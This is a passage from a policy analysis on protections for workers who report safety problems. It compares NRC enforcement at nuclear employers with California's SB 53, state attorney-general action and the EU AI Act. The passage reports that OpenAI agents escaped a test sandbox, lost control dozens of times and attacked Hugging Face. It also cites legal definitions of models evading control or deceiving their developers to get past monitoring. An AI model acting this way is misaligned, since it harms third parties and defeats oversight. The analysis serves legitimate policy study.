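Without a license, the first of these would have remained, since the NRC could still have subpoenaed personnel files and questioned managers. But a subpoena can only obtain existing documents and testimony about what people already know, and the university had not yet assessed whether its staff were afraid. The NRC wanted the university to find out. The NRC can make an unlicensed employer explain itself after a notice of violation, but there was no violation here, and an unlicensed employer could have declined a demand for information. So the license mattered most when people were afraid and nobody could prove who had frightened them, which is the situation a ban on retaliation handles worst.

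The university took nearly five months to respond instead of 60 days. It wanted to see the investigators' evidence first and asked for more time. Matthews (2001), in *Request for Additional Time to Submit Response*, considered the university's records request late but granted the extension. The university's consultants delivered their assessments in July. An action plan followed in August, promising an ombudsman panel, training for managers and staff, regular focus groups and a written policy against retaliation.

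By then the NRC had opened a second investigation, and this one did find a violation. A senior research scientist had written to the university's provost about a conversation with an Energy Department official, who seemed concerned about how much commercial work the reactor was doing. The director of the reactor, known as MURR, gave the scientist a formal warning stating that he was "not authorized to discuss MURR management, priorities, etc." with government officials. The university argued that researchers do not get to choose a reactor's direction and that people should not mistake tough management for a chilled environment. That is a fair point about research priorities, but it doesn't seem to justify telling an employee not to talk to the government.

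In October 2001 the NRC proposed a $3,000 fine (*Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, 2001). The university earned no credit for finding the problem, but it did for the corrective action described in its answers to the March letter. Without that credit, the usual formula would have doubled the fine to $6,000.

Both sums were too small to matter much to a university. The letter was more useful because it led to an outside assessment and a plan that the NRC could criticize in detail. The agency noticed, for example, that the university had not made clear whether all employees could use the ombudsman panel or only researchers. It also objected to making people try other channels before going to the panel. It is less clear whether the staff became less afraid. The 1994 violations had also led to corrective action, and seven years later the NRC was asking why it hadn't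 lasted.

### Employers with no license

The NRC has long claimed authority over companies that only supply the nuclear industry. Its 2012 Enforcement Policy applied to contractors, vendors of safety-related components, and the employees of both (NRC). Two disputes from the 1990s show how far this authority goes and how slowly it can work.

Construction Products Research and its affiliate Five Star Products made grout and concrete for nuclear plants. Edward Holub, the research director, told the NRC about problems with how they tested their products. Between December 1992 and January 1993, the companies put him on leave, told his colleagues not to discuss the NRC's investigation with him, shut him out of his office and fired him.

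The NRC subpoenaed employment records, and the manufacturer fought the subpoena for about two years, arguing that the agency had no jurisdiction over "mere suppliers". A federal appeals court upheld the subpoena in January 1996, according to Cordes (1996) in *Litigation Report*. The judges relied on the broad view courts usually take of an agency's power to investigate. They left open whether the NRC could punish a supplier, since it had not yet tried.

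The NRC tried two years later. Its *EA-97-471* (1998) cited both companies for a Level I violation because their presidents and vice presidents were responsible. The NRC demanded a reply under oath within 30 days, including reasons to believe that employees were now free to raise concerns. This was close to what it would ask of Missouri, but the only authority it cited for the oath was section 161c. It could not use sections 182 and 186 because the companies had no license. It could still require an answer because it had a proven violation.

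The NRC did not impose a fine. The rule at the time banned retaliation by contractors but did not explicitly provide for fining them, and the agency was already in court over whether it could fine unlicensed companies.

That other case concerned Thermal Science, which sold fire barriers to nuclear plants. The NRC accused the company of lying about who had tested them, and in 1996 proposed penalties of $900,000 for nine violations. Thermal Science replied that the agency couldn't fine a company without a license. Travers (1999) answered in *EA-95-009* that sections 161b and 161i let the Commission issue any regulations it needs to protect public health and do not limit whom it may regulate. The NRC had used that authority to write a rule on deliberate misconduct that expressly covered suppliers.

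No court resolved the argument. A district court dismissed Thermal Science's suit because the company had not first gone through the agency's own process. In December 1999 the company agreed to pay $300,000, a third of the original amount, and both sides avoided more litigation, according to the NRC's *Thermal Science Agrees to $300,000 Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999). General Atomics, which the NRC wanted to hold responsible for cleaning up a subsidiary's site, had made the same objection and also failed to stop the agency partway through its process. Courts have mostly told unlicensed companies to wait for the agency's final decision, and these companies settled or gave up before a court ruled on the objection.

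After the Thermal Science case ended, the NRC returned to the gap in its retaliation rule. In 2007, fourteen years after Holub lost his job, it adopted the amendment that allowed it to fine contractors.

This suggests that a speak-up requirement can work without a license if a statute names a regulator, a duty and the people who owe it. Congress has even based penalties on a contract by letting the Energy Department fine contractors it indemnifies if they break whistleblower protections (Section 234A of the Act, U.S. Code). But the nuclear cases are weaker precedents than they look. The 2007 rule reaches an employer only if it was a contractor or subcontractor of a regulated company when the worker spoke up. The NRC could also put pressure on such a company through its customers. By the time the NRC cited Five Star, an earlier enforcement action had stopped the firm from selling safety-grade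 products to licensed plants. AI developers have no licensed customers through whom a regulator could put pressure on them, so a statute would have to name them directly.

### Millstone

The NRC's most extensive effort to repair a work environment was at Millstone, a three-reactor plant that Northeast Utilities ran in Waterford, Connecticut. In 1993 the agency fined the company $100,000 over the treatment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported faults in safety instruments. Another engineer, George Galatis, objected to the way Unit 1 moved all its fuel into a storage pool during refueling. He eventually took the matter to the NRC, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put him on its cover. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut down, Unit 1 after a refueling stop and the other two because of technical problems.

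In September 1996, an NRC review group reported that managers at Millstone had discouraged dissent for years and handled employees' concerns badly. On October 24, the agency ordered the company to produce a plan for dealing with safety concerns and preventing retaliation against those who raised them, and to hire an independent third party, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants.

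The overseers interviewed employees, read the files on their concerns and watched how managers behaved. They judged progress against four criteria:

- whether employees were willing to raise concerns
- whether line managers resolved the concerns effectively
- whether the separate employee concerns program worked for people who did not want to go to their managers
- whether management could recognize retaliation and deal with it.

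Only the last criterion resembles anything in 10 CFR 50.7. The other three cover the channels for raising concerns and the workplace climate, and the NRC otherwise had no rule on either to enforce.

The company changed its nuclear leadership, rebuilt the concerns program and trained its supervisors, but the improvement was uneven. In August 1997, with the overseers already at work, managers dismissed two contract workers who had raised concerns about motor-operated valves. Little Harbor criticized the dismissals, and the company then set up a board of executives to review serious discipline in advance, much like the check Southern Nuclear accepted in 2019. An ordinary investigation might have taken a year or more to produce the same result.

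The commissioners had reserved the decision on restarting each reactor for themselves, and they had to be satisfied with the work environment, among other things. They let Unit 3 restart in mid-1998, and Unit 2 followed in 1999. Unit 1 never reopened. The NRC lifted the oversight order in 1999.

Millstone is the best evidence that a regulator can improve the climate for speaking up as well as punish retaliation, but it is a single, unusual case. The company was replacing its managers and rechecking the plants' designs at the same time, so no one can say how much the overseers contributed. The order also came when all three reactors were closed, and every month of delay cost the owners a great deal of money. In December 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million penalty for a long list of violations at Millstone, its largest proposed penalty up to then, but still small compared with the cost of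 the shutdown. I doubt the same order would have worked nearly as well on a plant that was running.

### What the figures show

The legal maximum for a penalty has grown a lot in nominal terms. When Congress created the power to impose penalties in 1969, it set a limit of $5,000 per violation and $25,000 for all violations in any thirty days. In 1980 it raised the limit per violation to $100,000 and dropped the thirty-day cap. Inflation adjustments have since brought the limit to $372,240, worth roughly what $100,000 was in 1980.

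The NRC proposes far less in civil penalties than the law allows. In 2025 it proposed roughly $200,000 across the whole industry, less than the maximum for one violation on one day. That total was about the same as its yearly average from 2014 to 2018.

These totals can't show whether retaliation is rare. A low figure could mean that employers behave well, that workers don't complain, that the NRC can't prove its cases, or that employers settle. Because of settlements, a year in which the agency won several good agreements might look inactive.

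Counts of allegations are also hard to interpret. Edwin Lyman told Utility Dive that, besides the complaints at TVA's Watts Bar and Browns Ferry plants in 2019, the NRC had five open investigations into alleged retaliation at TVA's headquarters. Many allegations can indicate a bad workplace, but a plant where everyone is too afraid to contact the NRC would produce none, so an increase after a chilling-effect letter might be a good sign.

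The substantiation rate, the share of allegations that investigators confirm, depends heavily on what one counts. Missouri's first investigation confirmed an allegation about the climate and rejected one about retaliation, so the rate was 50% overall but zero for retaliation. The NRC found retaliation at the same reactor within a year. In TVA's case, investigators substantiated both workers' allegations, but the staff later withdrew every violation. A table of investigation results would count those allegations as successes, while a table of final penalties would leave them out. A low rate is also ambiguous, since an unproved complaint may still be true.

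To judge whether the system works, we would want to know how many workers noticed a hazard and kept quiet, and how that number changed after the NRC acted. Enforcement statistics don't measure this. Repeated interviews at the same site, as at Millstone, come closer. Individual employers' records are mixed at best. Missouri and TVA both had new trouble after promising to improve, though we can't tell from either case how the employer would have behaved without a regulator.

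### Why there is no rule on the work environment

Missouri's investigators found frightened staff but no violation. An obvious remedy would have been to legally require a workplace where staff are not afraid to speak up. The NRC had considered a similar question in February 1995, when it published a draft policy statement on the work environment for comment.

Private citizens and industry representatives commented on the draft. Some objected that it described employee concerns programs and the supervision of contractors in too much detail. They thought the NRC was using these passages to impose new requirements without following the federal procedure for making rules or its own backfit rule, which makes the agency justify new demands on existing plants. Others doubted that concerns programs helped build a safety culture, or thought the NRC should just use its existing penalties against employers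 who retaliate. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, met with the agency twice and submitted its own version of the text.

The final statement of May 1996 gave the industry much of what it wanted. The NRC said that concerns programs were optional and that its suggestions "do not establish new requirements". It argued that the best improvements come from within a company and that what works for one plant may not suit another. It also accepted that a separate reporting channel may be impractical for an employer with only a few staff.

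Critics wanted something firmer, and in August 1999 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to require training on the retaliation rules for every supervisor, from the first line up (NRC). The proposal was modest and easy to enforce, because an inspector can check training records without having to judge whether workers are afraid to raise concerns. But a manager could complete the course and learn only how to document a dismissal more carefully.

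The NRC passed the petition to a task group set up in April 2000 to review its handling of retaliation cases. The group held 12 public meetings and reported in 2002, and NRC staff then gave the commissioners four options. In March 2003 the commissioners refused to start a rule on the work environment, which would have created a duty that depends on how employees feel. At the same time, they approved, without comment, the proposal that led to fines on contractors, which extended a ban on acts that investigators can document.

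There was a reasonable case for their choice. An inspector who grades a work climate must interpret surveys and interviews, and employers would contest each interpretation, much as Missouri did when it defended tough management. Managers might also coach staff on their answers. The NRC has had trouble with its own climate. In January 2018 it internally circulated a 100-page study of reprisal and chilling effects among its employees, written by the official who had run its programs for dissenting staff. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists concluded that the agency had a chilled work environment (Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*).

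Instead of trying to regulate feelings, the Commission could have required specific steps that inspectors can verify, such as a periodic independent survey, a review of serious discipline before it takes effect, and a deadline for answering concerns. Section 187 of the Act makes every license subject to changes in the NRC's rules, so one rule could have bound every reactor operator at once. Without such a rule, the agency has to obtain these commitments one employer at a time, usually after somebody has been punished.

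## What can state attorneys general do to an AI developer that silences its staff?

A state attorney general can investigate an AI company, sue it and negotiate a settlement, but can't inspect it at will or suspend its right to operate, as the NRC can with a reactor owner. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is best placed to act, because many leading developers are based in the state and because SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts speak-up duties on them directly.

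SB 53 forbids retaliation, but its penalty of up to $1 million doesn't cover it. To punish a company that silences its staff, California Attorney General Rob Bonta would have to show that the company also broke a promise in its published safety framework, or use the state's older unfair competition law.

### Whom SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars every frontier developer from punishing covered employees for certain reports, or using a policy or contract to prevent those reports. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring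 in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

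Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside testing organizations, which matters for OpenAI's dismissals.

It isn't clear how many people count as covered employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, calls the definition ambiguous. On a broad reading, it includes anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of a model. On a narrow reading, it includes only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, so an engineer may not know whether she is protected before she speaks up.

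All other employees have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Neither law protects contractors, though LawAI points out that AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

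Suppose Dana, the engineer who reported a skipped test, works for a large developer in California. If the company's published framework promised that test, skipping it broke SB 53, and the law protects her whatever her job is. If the framework left the test optional, and skipping it broke no other law, she is protected only if she is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that skipping it created a catastrophic risk. Someone who notices one skipped test will rarely know whether it created such a risk. LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage people from reporting, which seems right, because the employee bears the risk of misjudging it.

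In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. So an employee who thought OpenAI should have told the state sooner would have needed some other violation to report, such as the company breaking a promise in its framework.

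### The anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. This goes further than the NRC did in 1996, when it told nuclear employers that separate programs for handling concerns were optional. To report, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53.

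Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. All frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending one every year and getting each employee to acknowledge it.

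These duties are sensible because an investigator can check them, for example by finding out whether the monthly updates were sent. The quarterly reports also make it harder for directors to say later that nobody told them.

The channel could still fail in practice. The California Legislature asked only for a "reasonable" process, and LawAI notes that a company could let its own lawyers run it, although they owe their duty to the company, not the employee. Nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to work out who made a report. If only a small safety team can use the channel, a manager may be able to guess.

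An employee whose name comes out may also find that SB 53 doesn't protect her from retaliation. She needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected. If her worry is honest but thinly supported, she could follow the company's procedure exactly and still have no claim under SB 53. The NRC wants people to raise concerns whether or not they have merit, but SB 53 only partly adopts that idea.

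### Why the $1 million penalty does not cover retaliation

The best-known number in SB 53 is its $1 million penalty, and it is easy to assume that it backs the whole law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* is narrower. It allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, against a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a document that the chapter requires
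- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the four violations listed in the penalty section do not include retaliation or failing to set up the anonymous channel. The legislature put the rules on both in the Labor Code, while the penalty section applies to failures under a chapter of the Business and Professions Code. A court is unlikely to add a fifth violation to such a specific list.

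LawAI instead puts the government penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which the state's Labor Commissioner can impose, and calls it "meagre". This reading fits the statute better than the $1 million one. But the $10,000 penalty comes from section 1102.5, which protects reports of suspected violations of law. That section would not protect an employee who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law, so even this penalty might not apply.

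If Dana's company skips a test that its framework promised and then fires her for reporting it, the company risks a $1 million penalty for skipping the test but only $10,000 for firing her. The NRC could seek about 37 times that $10,000 for a single act of retaliation.

### Can a promise in the framework fill the gap?

The penalty list includes failing to comply with one's own framework, which suggests a way around this. If a developer's framework says it will not punish staff who raise safety concerns, and it then punishes one, it has arguably broken that rule, and Bonta could seek up to $1 million.

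The statute supports the argument fairly well. The California Legislature defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. A rule that lets staff report a skipped test without fear is an organizational protocol that helps manage risk. The framework must also describe how the company approaches ten topics, and a speak-up promise belongs under one of them, the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its own processes. The company must comply with its framework, with no exception for promises about staff.

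A company would probably reply that the legislature dealt with retaliation separately, in the Labor Code, and that Bonta can't get a penalty a hundred times larger by relabeling retaliation. But SB 53 makes its employee remedies "cumulative" with those under other state laws and requires courts to read the act liberally. So if the promise is clear, Bonta should have the stronger argument.

The harder problem is that no company has to make the promise. None of the ten topics mentions employees who raise concerns. A company that does make the promise can later remove it without anyone's consent, though if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that promises its staff a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises nothing, which discourages developers from making such promises.

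The wording of a developer's commitments also matters. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to give staff an anonymous way to report noncompliance and to have a policy protecting those who did from retaliation. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI let any employee raise concerns about violations under a separate company policy and promised to track and investigate those concerns.

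Neither text would be an easy basis for a penalty. Anthropic could say that it had promised only to have a protective policy, which it did have, and that breaking the policy in one case did not break the framework. OpenAI's text promised an investigation, so an employee whose report was never investigated would have a stronger case than one whose report was investigated but who was fired for making it. Developers revise these documents often, and a case would depend on the version in force when the company punished the employee. Bonta would need a blunter promise to enforce, such as one not to dismiss anyone for reporting a suspected breach of the framework.

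An early dispute shows how a company can use unclear wording in its own safety framework to contest an alleged violation. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misaligned behavior that the rating required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence, so it relied on substitute tests.

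Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a breach would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 mostly requires companies to choose their own plan, follow it and not lie about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since then, no action for an SB 53 penalty seems to have become public.

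If a company can dispute the meaning of a technical safeguard, it can even more easily dispute a promise to "take concerns seriously." The promises most likely to hold up are those that commit the company to specific, routine steps, such as answering every report within 30 days or having someone outside the team review the dismissal of a safety researcher.

Bonta could also use the ban on misleading statements. Suppose a company's framework protects staff who report problems, and the company announces that it has fully complied with the framework, knowing that it fired someone for reporting a problem. That announcement could cost the company up to $1 million, even though the firing alone would not. SB 53 excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so Bonta would need evidence of what managers knew.

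### What an employee can win in court

Covered employees don't have to wait for Bonta to act, because SB 53 lets them sue on their own. The burden of proof is nearly the same as under the NRC's rule. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. SB 53 doesn't define retaliation, so a court may have to decide whether a long paid suspension counts. TVA beat the NRC on that question.

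The most useful remedy is a temporary injunction, which an employee can request early and which might return her to her job while the case runs. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees", and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. This could matter a lot to Dana's colleagues, who might see her back at her desk within weeks instead of hearing about back pay two years later. The company could still discipline her for unrelated conduct, and would no doubt give that as its reason for any discipline.

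*Kim v. X.AI*, which Devin Kim filed in June 2026, shows what an employee faces without SB 53. Kim worked at xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk that is now part of SpaceX. The allegations below come from his lawyers' account, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about 30 employees. From December 2024 he complained that the company put too little into safety and warned that its chatbot, Grok, might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 Grok generated public posts praising Hitler, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. In August he sent the legal department a report finding that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups. He planned to present this work to xAI's leaders in the week of September 15.

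On September 15, Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him, saying that the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there were no grounds for firing him. According to the complaint, Hendrycks told Kim later that night that Ba had kept changing his reason, and most of the safety team eventually left xAI.

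The governor signed SB 53 two weeks after Kim lost his job, so none of his five claims relies on it. Two are for retaliation under the Labor Code. The others are for wrongful discharge, unfair competition and breach of the duty of good faith in his employment contract.

The older law protects reports of violations but not of danger, so Kim's lawyers had to tie each of his concerns to a specific law. For the weapons instructions, they cite a federal statute against distributing information about explosives and other weapons. For the racial bias, they cite a section of the state's Government Code saying that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. That wording looks more like a statement of principle than a prohibition, and xAI could argue that it can't be violated.

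SB 53 would have made the weapons part of the case easier. Kim was on the safety team collecting data on catastrophic risks, so the law would probably have covered him, and a biological weapon is the sort of danger the legislature had in mind. But the report he was about to present was about bias, which is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. He would have had to show that his warnings about weapons also contributed to his dismissal. When a safety researcher has raised several complaints, a company might escape liability under SB 53 by attributing the dismissal to one the law doesn't cover.

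Kim asks for damages, including punitive damages in proportion to the defendants' ability to pay, and for a declaration that they broke the law. He doesn't specifically ask for his job back or for xAI to change how it treats its staff. His damages could be large, because he says xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, and SpaceX was preparing what his lawyers expected to be the largest stock offering in history. LawAI suggests suits like this may deter companies even if a $10,000 fine does not, which is plausible for a company whose engineers hold valuable stock.

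Kim's claim still depends on one person's willingness to sue, and he filed it nearly nine months after he lost his job. It could also end in a private settlement. In a newer case, SB 53 would limit what a settlement could keep secret, because it bars developers from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A developer could not pay a covered employee to keep information from the attorney general, though it might still pay her not to talk to reporters or former colleagues.

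### New York and Illinois

New York's labor law would protect Dana better in some ways. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person, so Dana would not need to estimate whether the skipped test endangered more than 50 people. But she would need to work in New York, and much of the industry's safety staff works in California.

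New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An employee in New York will probably still rely on the state's labor law if her employer punishes her. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and its most distinctive requirement is independent audits. New York could usefully add California's anonymous channel, with its monthly updates, to its own broader protection, and California could adopt New York's lower threshold.

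### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorneys general can question an AI developer without a licensing regime, and they can act quickly when a failure becomes public. On August 3, 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

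California Attorney General Bonta went furthest. He opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and operating company in San Francisco.

In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, used a flawed test environment, and misled the public about its precautions. He also says the company recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI,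 alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

In the part of the suit closest to a speak-up case, Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development". He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If employees saw the signs and couldn't get anyone to act, the reporting channels failed and a court might reasonably order better ones. If nobody saw them, OpenAI needs better monitoring, and protecting staff who speak up would not have helped.

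To find out, Bonta needs internal messages, which he says he hasn't yet received. He accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by responding with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI disputes this, and its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri also said that Bonta seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

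The NRC had similar trouble with Five Star, the unlicensed grout manufacturer, which fought a subpoena for about two years. Bonta went to court less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena. The suit should help him, because his lawyers can now use discovery to demand documents and question managers under oath. They could ask who warned about the test environment and what happened to those people. An attorney general investigating a company's culture has good reason to ask this even if he hasn't alleged retaliation.

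### What unfair-competition law adds

Bonta based his complaint on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, and did not cite SB 53 in the caption. The omission is a little surprising because, according to Headwaters Wire, he alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. If he can prove that, it looks like the kind of breach that SB 53 penalizes. He may have left SB 53 out because its penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Under the laws he chose, he can also ask for an injunction and for orders that OpenAI give up profits and clean up the alleged nuisance.

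The same law could also apply to retaliation. It bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a company that punishes a whistleblower in breach of the Labor Code acts unlawfully. Kim's lawyers make this argument in one of their five claims. If it succeeds, an attorney general should be able to use it too, without having to find a promise in the company's framework.

The penalty would be trivial in a case about one employee. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so a company would pay $2,500 for one dismissal.

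| Legal basis | Who would seek the penalty | Maximum for one violation |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Labor Commissioner | $10,000 |
| Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general | $2,500 per defendant |
| Breach of a speak-up promise in the framework | Attorney general | $1 million |
| NRC rule against retaliation, for comparison | NRC | $372,240 |

In Bonta's current case, the total penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. Two defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of the 80 losses of control counts as one violation, or $88 million if each of the 17,600 hostile actions does. Firing an employee could be divided into far fewer violations, so the injunction would matter more than the fine.

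### Could a settlement work like a confirmatory order?

An attorney general can settle a lawsuit and ask the judge to enter the terms as a judgment, which gives a result similar to the NRC's confirmatory orders. If the company breaks a term, the attorney general can go back to the same court, which can hold the company in contempt.

As with an NRC order, the parties can agree to more than a judge would impose after a trial. A judge who finds that OpenAI's test environment was unsafe might order it to fix the environment, but would probably hesitate to redesign how the company handles dismissals. In a settlement, OpenAI could accept that in exchange for smaller penalties and no finding against it, much as Southern Nuclear did in 2019. The nuclear cases suggest some terms:

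- an independent review before the company dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern
- a yearly staff survey by outsiders, with the results going to the attorney general
- a monitor with access to employees and to the files on their concerns, like the one at Millstone
- a fixed period of several years, which the court can extend if the survey results are poor.

Bonta would have to ask for such terms, and there is no public sign that he has. According to Barmann, Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop its risky activities with its models. He could easily argue that the case involves staff if the evidence shows that employees saw the warning signs. Without that evidence, OpenAI could fairly say that the terms have nothing to do with the case.

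A settlement is weaker than an NRC order in a few ways. An attorney general can't send inspectors to check whether a company is keeping its promises, and has to negotiate for a monitor or wait for a complaint. The NRC can open talks as soon as its investigators find retaliation, while Bonta may need to litigate for a long time before a company takes the threat seriously. Congress could also override state AI laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law.

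Timing gives Bonta some leverage. OpenAI has been planning to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike an open lawsuit in which the state accuses the company of losing control of its products. OpenAI might therefore sign terms it would otherwise refuse. The pressure is weaker than it was at Millstone, though, because OpenAI can still sell its shares with a lawsuit pending.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

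California and Delaware once had something close to a licensing power over one AI developer, OpenAI. It began as a charity, and state attorneys general oversee charities' assets. When OpenAI wanted to reorganize its business as a for-profit company, it had to satisfy California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings. Bonta approved the plan in October 2025 after winning concessions, according to the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025).

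Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the concessions included a binding security agreement, under which an internal committee reviews each model's safety and security. Jennings obtained similar terms, including that the committee stay under the nonprofit and have the power to stop a model's release, and that directors put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions.

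The publicly reported terms cover who makes safety decisions, not the employees who raise concerns. Even so, a committee that reviews every model and can halt a release would be an obvious place for a worried researcher to go, if she could reach it without going through her manager. Bonta and Jennings could have made that access a condition with little added burden on OpenAI, since SB 53 was already going to require quarterly reports to the company's directors.

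This kind of power is hard to repeat because it depended on OpenAI being a charity that wanted the states' approval. The states have nothing comparable over Google or xAI. Their power is also weaker once the company has the approval. Within a year of the approval, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Bonta based his suit on laws that apply to any business in California. A coalition that includes a branch of the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has asked him to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation is keeping its commitments under the agreement and whether those commitments are strong enough to provide independent oversight.

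## What do the EU AI Act and its code of practice require, and who enforces them?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and take its models off the European market. No American attorney general has comparable powers. The EU's AI Act created these powers, but it regulates models and has little to do with how companies treat their staff. Only developers that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to let staff raise concerns, and the ban on retaliation comes from national laws based on the EU's Whistleblower Directive. A researcher who loses her job for speaking up would have to take her case to a national court or authority, because the Commission can't reinstate her.

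| Text | What it requires | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | Providers of those models in the EU | European Commission |
| Code of practice, Measure 8.3 | Promote a healthy risk culture | Nobody by law; companies that sign promise to follow it | AI Office, which monitors signatories |
| Whistleblower Directive | Protect people who report breaches | Member states, whose own laws then bind employers | National authorities and courts |

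### The Act's duties on models

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based "in a third country" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act calls these companies providers, so OpenAI and Anthropic are providers even though they are based in California.

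The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission is reviewing this threshold, which is a tenth of SB 53's.

The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of these models to test them and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

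None of these duties mentions employees. The Commission could argue that a company isn't seriously assessing risks if it punishes people for finding them. But the Commission would have to show that the assessment itself was inadequate, and a company can fire a good researcher and still produce a thorough assessment.

### What signatories promise their staff

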